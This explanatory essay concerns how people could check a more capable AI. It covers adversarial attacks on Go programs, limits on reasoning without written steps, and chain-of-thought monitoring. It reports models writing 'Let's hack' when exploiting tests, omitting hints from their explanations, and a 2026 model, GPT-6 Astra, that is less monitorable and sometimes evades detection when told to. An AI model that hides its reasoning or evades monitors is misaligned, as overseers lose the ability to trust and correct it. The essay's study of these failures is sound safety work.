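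A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the experiment measured how far the grandmasters came to agree with the machine and could not have detected a wrong concept. It also provides little evidence about concepts that people can never learn, because the third stage discarded any concept that another machine could not learn from examples.

### Strong players with blind spots

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, notes that AlphaZero might be vulnerable to positions designed to mislead it. Researchers had by then found such a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo set to play at a superhuman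 level. Ordinary amateurs could beat this program, but it beat KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Letting KataGo search much further reduced the problem but did not remove it, presumably because the search relied on the same faulty estimates.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of defending Go programs against attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the new attacks exploited the same general weakness. That weakness remained as of that test, even though Go has exact rules and programs had dominated it for years.

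These losses make a track record harder to interpret. Someone who watched KataGo play 300 ordinary opponents would probably have seen 300 wins, because people rarely reach the bad positions by accident. An opponent who looks for such a position will reach it nearly every time. If the superior mind has a good record on bridges, the engineers could pay somebody to look for designs it gets wrong, including odd ones that no one would build. They also have some reason to trust their own judgement, since a fairly good amateur Go player can see that KataGo is about to lose a large group of stones even when KataGo estimates that it is winning.

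### One pass through a language model

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token with a forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a series of layers. Each layer works on the previous layer's results, and the last gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and begins again.

Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a single forward pass can make a huge number of comparisons. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps the pass can do in sequence. In Locke's terms, it has a very large comprehension but allows only a short chain of reasoning.

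Suppose that a list gives everybody's manager in a large company, and the question is who stands eight levels above Ann. The obvious way takes eight look-ups, each of which needs the result of the last. If one layer can do one look-up, that uses eight layers. A wide machine can do better:

1. It finds the manager's manager of everybody on the list at the same time.
2. It applies that result to itself, which gives the person four levels above everybody.
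3. It does so again, which gives the person eight levels above.

Three rounds replace eight, and ten would reach 1,024 levels. So doing more work in parallel can sometimes reduce the number of steps that must be done in sequence. But some calculations have no known shortcut of this kind. If a rule scrambles a number, then scrambles the result, and so on a thousand times, nobody knows a general way to do the last scramble without doing the others first.

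A model can get round this limit by writing. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, which the next pass can read. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can do at most 100 layers of computation in a row. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it can do up to 100,000, but it has to write a token at least every 100 layers. The written chain of thought is its working memory, as pen and paper are for a person doing long division.

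That helps a checker as long as the stretches of computation between written tokens stay short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything a person could read. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, builds on this measure. Redwood wants companies to publish information about how long a chain their designs allow.

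Designers can also lengthen the stretches of computation between written tokens. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends information through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. A model that went through 50 layers four times could take 200 steps in a row. The safety experts whom Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

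### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure what a model does at a glance by forbidding it to write any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* did this with easy mathematics problems and reported how long a person would need for the hardest problems a model could solve half the time. Another model estimated these human times, which the post describes as its main weakness.

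In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues extended the method to 43 sets of questions and 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They included coding, puzzles and planning as well as mathematics, and timed people on some of the questions. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that take a person around three minutes. The length of task that models can manage this way had doubled roughly every 373 days, although the estimate could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning. Most of the progress since GPT-4 has therefore come from models writing more, and less from improvement in what they can do in one pass.

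On that trend, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra already at between eight minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The post also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

These figures are less reliable than those for earlier models. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 sets of questions, so the test had too few questions it could not answer. The standard calculation, using the questions with short answers, gave two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of very long questions, assumed that Astra would get them all wrong, and got 19 minutes. When they left out the sets on which Astra's scores hardly varied, they got nine minutes. For the 16 sets that each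 gave a usable result, the median was two or three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure, but these were the sets that Astra found hardest.

The scores themselves involve fewer assumptions:

| Questions answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups in several steps | 63% | 100% |
| Cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Grid-pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
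| Harder grid-pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Hash calculations | 4% | 20% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets. The researchers gave Astra a different instruction, which helped it to answer immediately, so the comparison is not perfectly fair, but the instruction could hardly explain a rise from 1 to 55 per cent. Astra made no mistakes on the look-ups, where a wide machine can take shortcuts like the one for Ann's managers, but it still failed most of the hash calculations, which scramble data in many dependent steps.

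Extra text can help a model even when the text is meaningless. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, probably because the extra tokens let each layer do more computation in parallel. This is slightly unsettling for a checker, because text can contribute to an answer in ways that reading it would not reveal.

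Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of thought may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to work out a long-term plan. They measured what models can do without writing, but did not test whether any model uses this ability to hide something.

### Reading the written steps

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, see the chain of thought as an unusual opportunity because a second system, the monitor, can read it and flag reasoning that seems to show an intent to harm. They report that models exploiting a flaw in a test often write this openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

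There are two reasons why reading a model's written steps can work as a check on its reasoning. On hard tasks, the model needs to write because it has no other working memory for a long chain of reasoning. On easier tasks, it may write out its thoughts from habit, learned from human text. The need is a much firmer basis for checking, since a model can drop a habit and still do the task. But even when a model needs to write, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to appear on the page. The rest may happen inside its forward passes, and the writing may stop resembling ordinary language.

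Most of the threats they list come from training. If companies reward a model only for right answers, the training does little to keep its notes readable. If they reward the notes for looking harmless, the notes may look that way whatever the model is doing. New designs may also let models reason without writing. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

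Several experiments show that a model's written notes can leave out what produced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to new questions, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent.

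But using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so these experiments tested whether models tend to write out their reasoning rather than whether they need to. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of such tests in general. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites work by Scott Emmons and others in which harder tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

An example from arithmetic suggests that the engineers should distinguish between using the written steps to check an answer and using them to learn how the model reached it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as children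 learn to do at school. Those steps prove that the answer is 95, but they are a false account of what happened inside the network.

The engineers can find out whether the bridge will fail by checking the superior mind's written steps one by one, as they would check a proof, even if it didn't actually reason that way. But to find out whether it is trying to deceive them, they need a true record of its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains everything a reader needs to reach the answer). Both seem better for judging whether the text works as a proof than whether it is a true record, since an invented justification could score well on each.

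One way to test the record is to alter it. Suppose the superior mind writes that lorries put 300 tonnes on the bridge and concludes that it will fail. The engineers change the figure to 30 and let the mind continue. If it still concludes that the bridge will fail, the conclusion probably did not depend on that line. The test is imperfect because a capable mind may notice the altered figure and correct it without writing that down.

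### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's more detailed report as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI tested the model with and without pressure to evade its monitors, and that OpenAI's standard measures of monitorability had fallen.

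OpenAI notes that its evidence of successful evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, which received about twice as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

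The fall in flags would be more reassuring if the monitoring had stayed equally good. Suppose an old model and a new model each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor notices 80 cases from the old model but only 40 from the new one. The number of flags halves, although the behaviour has not improved. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so weaker monitoring is probably not the whole explanation. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised six days after the release) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

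Whether the risk is confined to tasks needing little reasoning also depends on what counts as little. If the rough estimates are right, one model could do about three minutes of human work without writing, and a later one released the same year could do a quarter of an hour or more. But assessing a whole bridge would take a person weeks, so Astra would have to write a great deal to do it. The engineers could expect to find most of the calculation on the page, but a decision to leave something out might take only seconds, so Astra might make it without writing it down.

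Humans can still ask a superior mind for a written argument after it reaches a verdict at a glance, and if it can produce a sound one, they can check it as they would check anyone's. They would then have a proof of the verdict but no record of how the mind reached it, because the mind would write the argument afterwards, knowing who was going to read it.
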